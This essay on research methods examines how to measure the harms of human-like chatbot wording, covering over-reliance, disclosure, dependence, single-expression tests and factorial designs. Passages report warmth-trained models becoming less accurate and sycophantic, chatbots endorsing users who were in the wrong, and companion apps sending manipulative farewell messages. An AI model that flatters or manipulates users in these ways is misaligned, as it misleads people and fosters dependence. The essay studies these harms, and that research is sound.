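The wording of survey items also affects what they measure. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study that measured participants' tendency to anthropomorphize by having them rate statements such as "I think AI is alive." But Freire and colleagues classify attributing life to something as animism and distinguish it from anthropomorphism, since people can regard a river as alive without attributing a human mind to it. Participants might also agree with the statement as a figure of speech. A researcher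 studying whether people believe AI is conscious would do better to ask them whether the system can feel pain, and then whether they would give anything up to prevent that pain.

### Trust and wrong advice

Over-reliance does harm when someone follows wrong advice and loses money, health or time. Trust ratings are the easiest proxy, but how much people say they trust a system may not match how often they check its answers. Akbulut and colleagues similarly warn that questionnaires and interviews may miss over-reliance that users are not aware of. They recommend also measuring behaviour in situations that closely resemble the decisions people make with a real assistant.

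Trust scales also partly measure anthropomorphism. The statement "The system has integrity," for example, attributes a human virtue to a program. A human-like style may therefore raise trust scores by making people more likely to agree with such statements, without making them more likely to act on the system's output.

A closer proxy is whether people follow advice that the experimenter knows is wrong. In three experiments summarized by Freire and colleagues, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and the option of consulting an AI assistant. They varied whether its answers were correct. Correct advice improved people's performance, and wrong advice made them do worse than people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant also raised their confidence, even when it led them to a wrong answer, so a survey of their confidence would not have detected the problem.

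Shaw and Nave did not vary how human the assistant seemed, so their result is not evidence about the effect of wording. The proxy also still differs from the harm, because a wrong answer to a puzzle has almost no consequences, and people may check more carefully when they ask about a drug or a mortgage.

### An invented example

Counting how often people follow wrong advice can also mislead if nobody counts how often they follow right advice. Suppose an experimenter compares a plain chatbot with a human-like one and finds the following:

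| | Plain style | Human-like style |
|---|---|---|
| People who follow wrong advice | 30% | 36% |
| People who follow right advice | 60% | 66% |

A study that tested only wrong advice would show that the human-like style increased over-reliance by six percentage points, or a fifth. But people also followed right advice six points more often, so with either style they followed right advice 30 points more often than wrong advice.

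Psychologists have a standard way to separate people's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. It comes from signal detection theory and uses a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which is different from Cohen's d:

d′ = z(share following right advice) − z(share following wrong advice)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. A d′ of zero would mean that people could not tell right advice from wrong. The plain style gives a d′ of 0.25 − (−0.52), or about 0.78 when calculated from the unrounded values, and the human-like style gives 0.41 − (−0.36), or 0.77. These values are practically the same, so people shown the human-like style are about equally able to tell right advice from wrong, but more willing to follow whatever the chatbot recommends.

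Whether this readiness does harm depends on how often the advice is right and what a mistake costs. Let p be the share of advice that is right, B the benefit of following right advice, and C the cost of following wrong advice, each compared with ignoring it. The average change per piece of advice is then:

change = 0.06 × [p × B − (1 − p) × C]

If the system is right 90 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 pieces of advice, people follow 54 more right ones and 6 more wrong ones with the human-like style. The style does net harm if the harm from following wrong advice is more than nine times the benefit from following right advice. That is probably not the case for recipes, since the harm of a spoiled dinner is about equal to the benefit of a good one, but it could easily be the case for drug doses. If the system were right only half the time, the style would do net harm if the harm from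 wrong advice were greater than the benefit from right advice.

Experimenters often make a large share of the advice wrong to collect enough cases. That is a sensible way to estimate the two percentages, but p has to come from the real system and task. The formula also assumes that the six-point rise is the same whatever the stakes, and it doesn't account for what people would have done without AI. An average can also hide who is harmed. If six people are poisoned and 54 have slightly better dinners, the benefit to the 54 doesn't compensate the six.

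A different style could produce a worse result that looks the same on a trust scale. Suppose it raised the share of people following wrong advice from 30 to 42 percent and left the share following right advice at 60 percent. If half the advice were wrong, people would follow 51 percent of it overall, up from 45 percent, the same as with the first style. But d′ would fall from 0.78 to 0.46, because people would be much worse at telling right advice from wrong. Only a study that includes both right and wrong advice can distinguish the two styles.

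### Disclosure

Any harm from telling a chatbot something private comes later. Akbulut and colleagues write that the information may pass to a company or an unknown third party, the user may be unable to withdraw it, and a leak could lead to harassment or blackmail. Researchers can't wait for a leak to happen, so as proxies they usually measure how much people reveal, how intimate it is, or how willing people say they are to reveal it.

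These proxies are very indirect measures of the harm, partly because much of the risk depends on what happens outside the conversation. The same confession could be harmless if the provider deletes it overnight but ruinous if the provider is hacked. Disclosure can also help people, as when a patient who mentions heavy drinking gets safer advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite evidence that human-like robots in healthcare can make people ashamed and reluctant to share critical information, so a human-like style could do harm there by reducing disclosure.

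A closer proxy would count only what people reveal beyond what the task requires. Someone asking about tax has to mention her income, but not her sister's divorce. If a human-like style leads her to say more about the divorce but no more about her income, she has taken on a risk without getting better advice. She may have gained some comfort, though, which a full account would have to include.

### Dependence and loneliness

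Emotional dependence is harder to define than following wrong advice. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, draws a useful boundary. Chatbot use becomes problematic when people lose control over it, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite conflict and real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder.

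Time spent is the simplest proxy but one of the weakest. The same hours can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing distress, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out. Intensive use may also be productive. For this reason, *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* reports daily use separately from its dependence score and warns against automatically treating even a high score as addiction or harm.

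*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes several ways researchers have built dependence scales. Some adapted scales of addiction to social media, smartphones or the internet. Others wrote new items about symptoms such as craving and withdrawal. These items may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, which is reliance on a tool to get things done. For example, a programmer who needs a chatbot to meet a deadline and a widower who talks to one every evening could both agree that they feel anxious when it is unavailable. Other scales measure strong emotional attachment but no signs of dependence, so someone who is fond of a chatbot but in full control of their use could score high.

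*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* says that some users feel "incompleteness" without access to AI, and that researchers have read such discomfort as evidence of a deeper bond. The example of the programmer shows why that reading is risky. An item about failed attempts to cut back, like one in the study PsyPost describes, is better evidence of lost control, although it depends on the user having wanted to cut back.

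That study also measured anxiety about relationships, attachment to the AI and the tendency to anthropomorphize, all by questionnaire. People who tend to agree with any statement will score high on several of these scales, which can create a correlation between them. Recording what people do avoids this problem. For example, De Freitas and colleagues, whose work Freire and colleagues review, studied companion apps that sent manipulative farewell messages when users tried to leave. The time people stay after saying goodbye directly measures how well they control their use, though a few extra minutes in one conversation are a small harm.

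Loneliness scales measure how lonely people feel, but the suspected harm is often a loss of human contact. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot may feel less lonely while seeing fewer friends, and the short scale in the table would record only the improvement. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These results are equally consistent with Replika comforting lonely people and with Replika keeping them lonely.

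*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* summarizes Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers, which found that chatbot use increased loneliness and that loneliness increased chatbot use. A questionnaire given only once can't separate these two effects. Researchers need to measure loneliness before and after people use a chatbot, and to record how much time they spend with other people.

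### Attachment, addiction or neither

Some psychologists think the field has been using clinical words too freely. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues published a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to Dolan, they found that people can form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

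Their standard comes from classic attachment theory, in which a bond counts as attachment if the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them when distressed, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and is distressed by separation. Liking a chatbot or using it often is not enough. The reviewers also separated physical robots, scripted chatbots and systems that generate their own text, since a finding about a furry care robot may not apply to ChatGPT.

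Of the 12 studies in the review, ten had passed peer review and two were preprints. The records of the original search had not survived, so the authors checked each included source afterwards, and they describe the set as non-exhaustive. The review's conclusion is that evidence is missing, which leaves open whether better studies would find attachment.

Other researchers define attachment more loosely. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines it as a one-way emotional bond, which many users who are fond of a companion app presumably have. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "attachment" means. But there is also a factual question, because attachment in the classic sense predicts behavior that fondness doesn't, such as turning to the chatbot before anyone else when in distress.

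Addiction is also disputed. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a viewpoint article that relies on emerging clinical observations, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose applying a behavioural addiction framework to intensive chatbot use. They suggest that such use may contribute to psychotic symptoms in rare, vulnerable cases. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports research by Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, who found that some people develop addictive patterns that affect their daily lives. The researchers think design is partly to blame.

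The best reply to Impram and colleagues is that distress can matter whatever it is called. When Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role-play, users on a Reddit forum expressed grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens these reactions to withdrawal, "even if not clinically diagnosable". *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* lists similar findings, including a Norwegian interview study of 25 people in which updates and glitches broke users' trust and caused grief, and Spanish research on a Replika forum where users wrote of "losing a lifeline". These groups are small or self-selected, so the findings show that such distress occurs but not how often.

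The reply seems right for comparing expressions. Someone testing whether "I'll miss you" does harm can record failed attempts to cut back, lost sleep and distress during an outage as separate outcomes. One four-week trial has measured separation distress in a similar way. If the phrase makes people lose sleep, a designer has a reason to remove it before psychologists agree on a diagnosis. A doctor deciding on treatment still needs to know whether a patient has an addiction, and a health service needs a strict definition to count cases.

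## Testing one expression at a time

To find out whether a claim such as "I'm worried" changes what people do, researchers need two replies that differ only in that claim. Suppose a user asks about a painkiller dose. Researchers randomly assign half the participants to read "That dose is too high" and the other half to read "I'm worried that dose is too high".

If the two groups behave differently, something other than the expressed worry could be the cause. "I'm worried that" also introduces an "I", lengthens the sentence and weakens the warning, since people can worry about a dose that turns out to be safe. A reader who takes the painkiller anyway may have responded to the doubt rather than the emotion. Testing a few more versions of the warning helps to separate these features.

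| Version | Speaks as "I" or "me" | Claims a feeling | Sounds less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That dose is too high." | No | No | No |
| "I think that dose is too high." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I'm worried that dose is too high." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "That dose is too high, and it worries me." | Yes | Yes | No |

The best way to test the effect of expressing a feeling is to compare "I'm worried" with "I think", because both use "I" and neither sounds certain. If people are less cautious after reading "I'm worried" than after reading the plain warning, but "it worries me" doesn't have this effect, the cause is more likely to be doubt than the feeling.

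### What to hold constant

Both versions of a reply should be about the same length, equally accurate and equally critical of the user's plan. The researcher should also use many different questions, because an effect found with one question about painkillers may depend on something peculiar to painkillers.

After measuring the outcome, researchers usually ask participants what they noticed. This manipulation check should cover the intended change (such as whether the chatbot expressed a feeling) and the most likely unintended ones (such as how certain it seemed). In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral. In a pretest with 98 people, participants rated the complimentary version 5.22 out of 7 for its encouraging, friendly manner and the neutral one 4.52. In the main experiment, with 224 people,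 the ratings were 4.97 and 4.81. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but it is so small that many participants may hardly have noticed the change. Wording can affect people without their awareness, so a weak check doesn't invalidate an observed effect, but it makes a finding of no effect much less informative.

Small changes in wording also require large samples. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size d at the usual significance threshold, each group needs roughly this many people:

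n ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 requires about 400 people per group, and detecting one of d = 0.1 requires about 1,600. To test all 19 types of expression in DeVrio and colleagues' taxonomy against one plain version at d = 0.1, a researcher would need 20 groups, or about 32,000 people. This is one reason so many studies change several expressions at once.

### Ways of making the change

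Editing replies by hand gives the most control, because the researcher can add two words and leave the rest unchanged. But it is slow, and it only works for replies written in advance, so participants can't hold a real conversation.

A language model can rewrite far more text. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* to study advice on personal conflicts. According to their 2025 preprint, they asked GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend while keeping the content the same. Somebody has to compare each pair of replies afterwards, because a model told to sound friendlier may also soften a criticism or drop a warning.

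Prompting, in which the researcher gives the chatbot standing instructions about its style, allows live conversation, but every participant sees different words. Instructions also tend to change more of the chatbot's style than the researcher wants. Sun and Wang told their neutral chatbot to avoid praise and emotion and to use a professional style, and they acknowledge that this made it more formal as well as less complimentary.

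Training a model on examples of the desired style is closest to what developers do, but it gives the least control, because training can change the model's answers as well as their phrasing.

Hand-edited pairs are best for first testing whether an expression has any effect, and prompted conversations are best for then testing whether the effect holds in ordinary use.

### Results for single expressions

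Two early experiments came close to the matched design. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues had 2,165 people in the United States use a simulated language model that referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". People rated its information as more accurate and less risky when it used "I", but in only one of the contexts tested.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This suggests that the "I" mattered but doesn't prove it, because two effects can be nearly the same size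 even if only one is statistically significant. Still, the experiment shows that a human-like expression can reduce over-reliance.

The evidence is less direct for claims of emotion. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) used 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, including emotionality, knowledge and the AI's reflection on its own internal states. Then 123 adults in South Korea rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage. Kang and colleagues fitted a regression for each participant to estimate how much each feature contributed to the ratings when the other seven stayed the same.

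The eight features predicted the ratings of 82 participants better than chance. Self-reflection raised perceived consciousness for 39 of them, emotionality raised it for 35, and knowledge lowered it for 39. Some people saw more consciousness in fluent writing and others saw less, so averaging across participants could hide the effect of fluency.

However, the passages were not matched. A passage in which a system reflects on its own nature probably also has a different subject from one that explains a fact, and the subject may be what impressed readers. The features also overlapped. Kang and colleagues accepted any feature with a variance inflation factor below 10, so the other seven features could predict almost 90 percent of its variation. Their result is most useful for choosing what to test next. A researcher could delete only the claim of emotion from one of these passages and see whether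 the ratings fall.

*CompanionSim* (2026) estimates the effects of separate behaviours on ratings by people in the United States. Claiming a relationship with the user lowered all four ratings (likability, human-likeness, emotional trust and trust in the system's competence). When a system attributed reasoning to itself, both kinds of trust fell. Critics usually suspect that such expressions build trust, so these results are a reason not to rank them by intuition. Statements that the system is an AI also lowered likability and trust in its competence. The ratings can't show whether this made people better at spotting wrong answers.

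### Taking expressions out

Researchers can also start from a human-like reply and remove something. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, compiled 28 types of intervention that people have proposed or used to make output less human-like. They began with earlier papers, then asked 350 people in the United States to each rewrite four AI replies to seem less human. Fifteen of the 28 types came only from these rewrites.

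The inventory is a good source of ideas for experiments, but many of the edits would make poor matched pairs because they also change what the user learns.

| Intervention | Example of an edit | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unprompted information | Cut a reminder to wait for an investigation before drawing conclusions | The reply loses a caveat |
| Remove advice | Cut "You should avoid eating ice cream because it is unhealthy" | The reply no longer recommends anything |
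| Remove personal opinions | Change "My favorite movie is" to "An iconic movie is" | A preference becomes a claim about the film |
| Disclose that the system is an AI | Change "I was a young teenager" to "I was a young AI" | A new false claim replaces the old one |
| Improve correctness | Fix errors in grammar or arithmetic | The reply becomes more accurate |

The last intervention is on the list because participants saw mistakes as human. It would confound a study of over-reliance, since people would follow less wrong advice simply because the chatbot gave less of it.

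The same edit can have opposite effects in different sentences. To make replies sound less human, participants removed expressions of uncertainty from some and added them to others. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues explain that "It seems that Lusaka is the capital of Zambia" sounds like a person hedging, while adding "It may be true that" to a statement about Taylor Swift's influence makes it sound more detached. An experiment on "removing uncertainty" would therefore have to specify what the system is uncertain about.

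Some replies need several edits. "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" suggests a self, empathy and curiosity. Removing all three means cutting the pronoun, the sympathetic phrase and the question, which leaves almost nothing to show a participant.

Much less is known about whether the interventions work. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five had tested whether the changes made it seem less human. *Dehumanizing Machines* is an inventory and doesn't test the effects of its 28 types on readers.

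One experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues offers evidence about disclosure, perhaps the most familiar intervention. They showed 801 people identically worded replies about a personal conflict, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a person had. Participants trusted the writer more, especially the writer's honesty and goodwill, when they were told it was a person. But the label made no significant difference to how right participants thought they were in the conflict or how willing they were to make amends. Disclosure could therefore lower trust ratings and leave people just as easy to influence.

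### Warmth, agreement and error

Warm replies tend to agree with users more and to contain more errors. When an experiment compares a warm chatbot with a plain one, an apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from the added agreement or errors.

The link to error is clearest in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and accuracy, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

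The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The gap grew to 11 points when the user's message stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London"), and to 11.9 points when it expressed sadness. The warm models were therefore least reliable with some of the users most likely to want warmth.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

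- *Length.* Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877, and short replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points.
- *Training as such.* Three of the models, retrained on the same conversations in a cold style, did about as well as the originals or better.
- *General damage.* Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except for the smallest model's score on the knowledge test.

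Telling models to be warm, without any training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a study of users. Suppose a plain model answers 20 percent of questions wrongly, its warm version answers 27.4 percent wrongly, and people follow 40 percent of the wrong answers from either version. Out of 1,000 questions, they follow 80 wrong answers from the plain model and about 110 from the warm one. Harm rises by more than a third, although the warm tone has made nobody more trusting. The whole increase should matter to a developer deciding whether to release the warm model, but a researcher ranking expressions needs to know the effect of tone when the answers are the same, which here is zero.

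The study has its own problem with bundled features, because "warmth" in the training examples included empathy, informal language, inclusive pronouns such as "we" and language that validates the user. A model trained to validate people's feelings might also learn to endorse their beliefs, since the two are similar. The researchers suggest a related explanation, that the human conversations in training data often contain situations where warmth and honesty conflict. All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of adding warmth would have the same result.

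Researchers have to vary tone and agreement independently to separate their effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did this with four dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In each, commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each of 804 participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done, in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one.

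Participants who read an approving reply judged themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who read a disapproving one. They were also 1.3 points less willing to apologize or make amends. Tone had no significant effect on either outcome. It affected only ratings of the AI's morality, in a way that depended on whether the reply approved, and this result barely reached significance. If the researchers had compared only a warm, approving chatbot with a neutral, disapproving one, they would have found a large effect and could easily have mistakenly attributed it to warmth.

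This is the best evidence so far that some "warmth effects" are actually effects of agreement. But with about 400 people for each tone, the study could not reliably detect an effect of tone smaller than d = 0.2. Participants also read only one reply about an imagined conflict. In another experiment, which did not vary tone, 800 people discussed their own real conflicts in a live chat. Approval again made them feel more in the right, by about one point.

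Agreement also comes with other changes in a reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain why they made people less willing to apologize. The study included no neutral verdict because people often read neutral replies as approval. The two-point difference is therefore between approval and disapproval, and would probably be smaller between approval and a reply that took no side.

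The researchers conclude that changing style is unlikely to work as an intervention. That seems fair for judgements about who was right, but they didn't measure emotional dependence or disclosure, which depend less on whether a reply takes the user's side. Tone can also change how people see a system when agreement is balanced across groups. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the complimentary chatbot scored 4.10 out of 7 for social presence (the sense of dealing with someone), and the neutral one scored 3.56.

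Researchers may be unable to separate warmth from agreement completely, because readers judge warmth partly by agreement. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that, when replies ranged over five levels from critical to extremely flattering, people found the critical ones least warm. More flattery did not keep making replies seem warmer, except at the highest level in conflicts about personal relationships. A critical reply in a friendly tone may therefore still seem cold, so researchers should check separately for critical and approving replies that readers notice the difference in tone.

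Personal details also make it harder to test warmth on its own. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who see a chatbot as personalized also tend to believe it is warm and competent. If the warm version says "That must be hard with two small children" and the plain one never mentions the children, an experimenter can't tell whether readers responded to the sympathy or to seeing that the system had used what they told it.

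### How other people describe AI

A journalist who writes that an AI "thinks" is also using human-like language, but testing this is different from testing a chatbot's own "I think". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested journalists' wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They prepared two versions of each of several published articles about language models and recommendation systems, keeping the content the same but making the wording more or less human-like. In one version, for instance, nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

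Before and after reading seven or eight pages, participants answered questions about loss of human control, replacement of workers, safety testing, AI's effect on society and who is responsible for harm. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people. This check showed that those people had followed the articles, but not that they had noticed the difference in wording.

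To distinguish "no effect" from "not enough data", Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the results:

BF = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

A value of 5 means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. The figure depends on which effect sizes the researcher considers plausible beforehand, so Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming smaller and larger effects and got generally similar results. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

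The experiment also included a separate group of 97 people who read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, to check that one reading session could change anyone's views. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society much less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. But the questions about safety testing were different before and after reading, which may explain some of the drop in confidence. For the other opinions, the evidence was inconclusive or favoured no change, so this check doesn't show that the experiment would have detected shifts in them.

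The result is good evidence that human-like wording in a few pages of explanation has little immediate effect on opinions about AI, but it is weak evidence about chatbots, because the participants were reading about a system rather than confiding in one, and nobody measured whether they would follow its advice. Experiments on chatbots' wording would still benefit from a similar safeguard. In the painkiller example, a researcher could add a group that reads "That dose could kill you". If that didn't make people more cautious than the plain warning, a finding that "I'm worried" has no effect would mean very little.

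## Testing whether expressions add up or cancel out

A chatbot's reply rarely contains just one human-like expression. Adding up the effects of expressions measured one at a time may not predict the effect of the whole reply, because one expression might make another more persuasive or redundant. Researchers test for this with a factorial experiment, in which different people see different combinations of the same expressions.

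Two expressions give four versions. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice, expression A is "I've thought hard about this" and expression B is "I want what's best for you". Some people read the plain advice, some read it with A, some with B and some with both. A simple model describes the percentage who follow the advice:

Y = b0 + b1A + b2B + b3AB

A equals 1 if the advice includes expression A and 0 if it doesn't, and B works the same way. The product AB equals 1 only if both are present. So b0 is the percentage who follow advice with neither expression, b1 is the change in that percentage when only A is added, and b2 is the change when only B is added. The interaction, b3, is the effect of both expressions together minus the sum of their separate effects.

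Say 10 percent follow the plain advice, 16 percent follow it with A and 14 percent with B. Then b1 is 6, b2 is 4, and simple addition predicts 20 percent for both together. The experiment might find something else:

| Share who follow the advice with both expressions | b3 | How the expressions combine |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | +6 | They reinforce each other |
| 20% | 0 | They add up |
| 15% | −5 | They partly offset each other |
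| 8% | −12 | Together they make people more cautious than plain text does |

Two expressions can also cancel out without interacting. If B were "I'm not sure, but" and lowered the share by six points, A and B together would leave it at 10 percent, the same as plain text. Each would still have its full effect, so a developer who removed B would raise the share to 16 percent.

### How the choice of scale changes the answer

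Researchers could also reasonably predict that the effects multiply. Expression A multiplies the share who follow the advice by 1.6 and B multiplies it by 1.4, so the prediction for both together would be 10% × 1.6 × 1.4 = 22.4%. Logistic regression, which researchers often use for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies the odds instead (the share who follow the advice divided by the share who don't), giving a prediction of 21.8%.

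Now suppose the experiment finds 21 percent. On the scale of percentage points, the expressions reinforce each other slightly, but on the other two scales they offset each other slightly. Whether effects "stack" therefore depends on the scale the researcher chooses. For harm, percentage points are usually the best choice because they convert directly into a number of people. If 20 percent of users follow wrong advice, the two expressions together account for an extra 100 people out of 1,000. If 22.4 percent do, they account for an extra 124.

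Some interactions don't depend on the choice of scale. In the table's third row, B raises the share from 10 to 14 percent on its own but lowers it from 16 to 15 percent when A is present. Because B's effect changes direction, the effects of A and B can't simply add up on any scale that keeps the percentages in order.

Rating scales cause a related problem. Someone who already gives a chatbot 6 out of 7 for human-likeness can raise that rating by only one point, however many expressions the researcher adds. The expressions will then seem to offset each other only because the scale stops at 7.

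### Why the question is expensive

DeVrio and colleagues' 19 types of expression form 171 pairs and 2^19, or 524,288, possible combinations, from none of the types to all of them. Testing every combination, with ten people per combination, would require more than five million participants.

Even a single pair takes many people. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose N people are divided equally among the four versions, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is then:

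standard error of a main effect = 2σ / √N

standard error of an interaction = 4σ / √N

A main effect is the average effect of one expression across versions with and without the other, so it compares one half of the participants with the other half. An interaction compares four quarters of the participants, each with its own chance error, so its standard error is twice that of a main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half as large, which Gelman considers a reasonable default, it takes sixteen times as many.

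By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a main effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 800 people in total. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes about 3,200, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 12,800. A study with 800 people has a 10 percent chance of detecting the smaller interaction, and when it does, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

These ratios depend on what "main effect" means. In the model above, b1 is the effect of A when B is absent. Its estimate uses only half of the participants, so it is less precise. An interaction as large as b1 therefore takes only twice as many people to detect as b1 does. The ratio is smaller because b1 is harder to detect, while the interaction still needs as many people as before.

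In the invented example, detecting A's six-point effect would take about 1,000 people, while telling 22.4 percent from 20 percent would take about 28,000. Detecting large offsetting effects takes far fewer people. If A works only when B is absent, the interaction is twice A's average effect, and the same sample is enough to detect both.

In the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the measured effects of two sets of chatbot changes added up almost exactly. The set that included the name and emoji raised perceived human-likeness by 0.204 points on its own, and the set that made the chatbot warmer, more empathetic and more inclined to ask social questions raised it by 0.181. Both together raised it by 0.386. But even with 2,400 participants, the published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the interaction of roughly −0.19 to 0.19, so the data don't rule out an interaction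 about as large as the effect of the second set.

### Ways to test fewer combinations

A fractional factorial design uses only some of the combinations, chosen so that each expression appears equally often with and without each of the others. For three expressions, four of the eight versions can be enough:

| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
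| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To estimate the effect of C, the researcher compares versions 3 and 4 with versions 1 and 2. The drawback of testing fewer versions is that this estimate also includes any interaction between A and B, because C appears only when A and B are both present or both absent. Testing a larger fraction of the possible versions avoids this. For 19 types, 512 well-chosen versions can separate all the single effects and all 171 pairwise interactions, as long as interactions among three or more types are negligible.

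This reduces the number of versions but not the number of people. Detecting an interaction of 0.1 still takes about 12,800 people, though the same people can be used to test every pair because everyone contributes to every comparison. With 171 pairs, eight or nine would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if no expressions interacted, so naming a few pairs in advance is safer. The replies would also be strange, because each would contain nine or ten types of human-like expression on average.

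Conjoint designs deal with the last problem. Participants see two replies side by side, each with a random selection of expressions, and choose one, for example by saying whose advice they would follow. If 1,000 people each do this with ten different pairs, the study collects 10,000 choices. This gives less information than one choice each from 10,000 people, but far more than one choice each from 1,000. The researcher can limit each reply to two or three expressions and leave out combinations that make no sense, such as a childhood memory next to "I'm just a language model". But comparing replies side by side draws attention to wording that a user might otherwise hardly notice, and researchers can't tell from quick choices whether someone becomes dependent over several weeks.

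Language models have made it easy to write the versions. For *CompanionSim*, a model generated 20 conversations for each of 112 pairings of a chatbot behaviour with a use. Each conversation targeted at most one behaviour, so the results can't show how two behaviours combine. An obvious extension would be to ask the model for two behaviours at a time, though somebody would have to check that both appeared.

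### A financial adviser with a face, a name and a friendly style

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested all eight combinations of three features in a chatbot that gave investment advice. The chatbot had either a picture of a computer or a photo of a person, was called either "bot#156" or "David", and was either procedural and distant or friendly and inclined to make small talk. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,256 people, over 90 percent from the United States, to one of the eight versions. Participants asked for advice with the help of suggested prompts, received a recommendation and filled in questionnaires.

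The friendly style increased perceived human-likeness the most, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.18). The photo added 0.20 points (d = 0.13), a borderline result, and the name added almost nothing (0.007).

The fully human-like version scored 0.57 points higher than the fully machine-like one, close to the 0.50 that adding the three effects predicts. The version with the photo and name but the machine-like style fits less well. It scored about 0.08 points lower than the fully machine-like one, although addition predicts 0.21 points higher. A human photo and name may add little if the chatbot writes like a machine. But this result may be due to chance, because each version had only about 157 people and there were several combinations to check. Reani and colleagues compared the versions with one another and did not report a test for interactions in human-likeness.

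They did run that test for trust, which they measured as confidence in the adviser's competence and a feeling of warmth and goodwill. None of the three features significantly changed either measure, alone or in combination. With this sample, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a main effect of about d = 0.16 or a two-way interaction of about 0.32. It is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect of any one feature on trust, but much weaker evidence that the features don't interact.

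Despite this, Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism makes advice seem less risky by increasing trust. They base this on a different comparison, between people who saw the adviser as more human and people who saw it as less human. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.22 more points of trust in the adviser's competence and 0.40 more points of trust in its goodwill. People who trusted its competence more also thought it less risky to follow the recommendation.

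The experiment randomized the photo, name and style, but not perceived human-likeness. The eight designs explained only 1.6 percent of the variation in perceived human-likeness. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between participants, and someone enthusiastic about AI may rate both human-likeness and trust highly. Participants also gave these ratings in one sitting, after the conversation. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis shows an association but doesn't establish a causal sequence.

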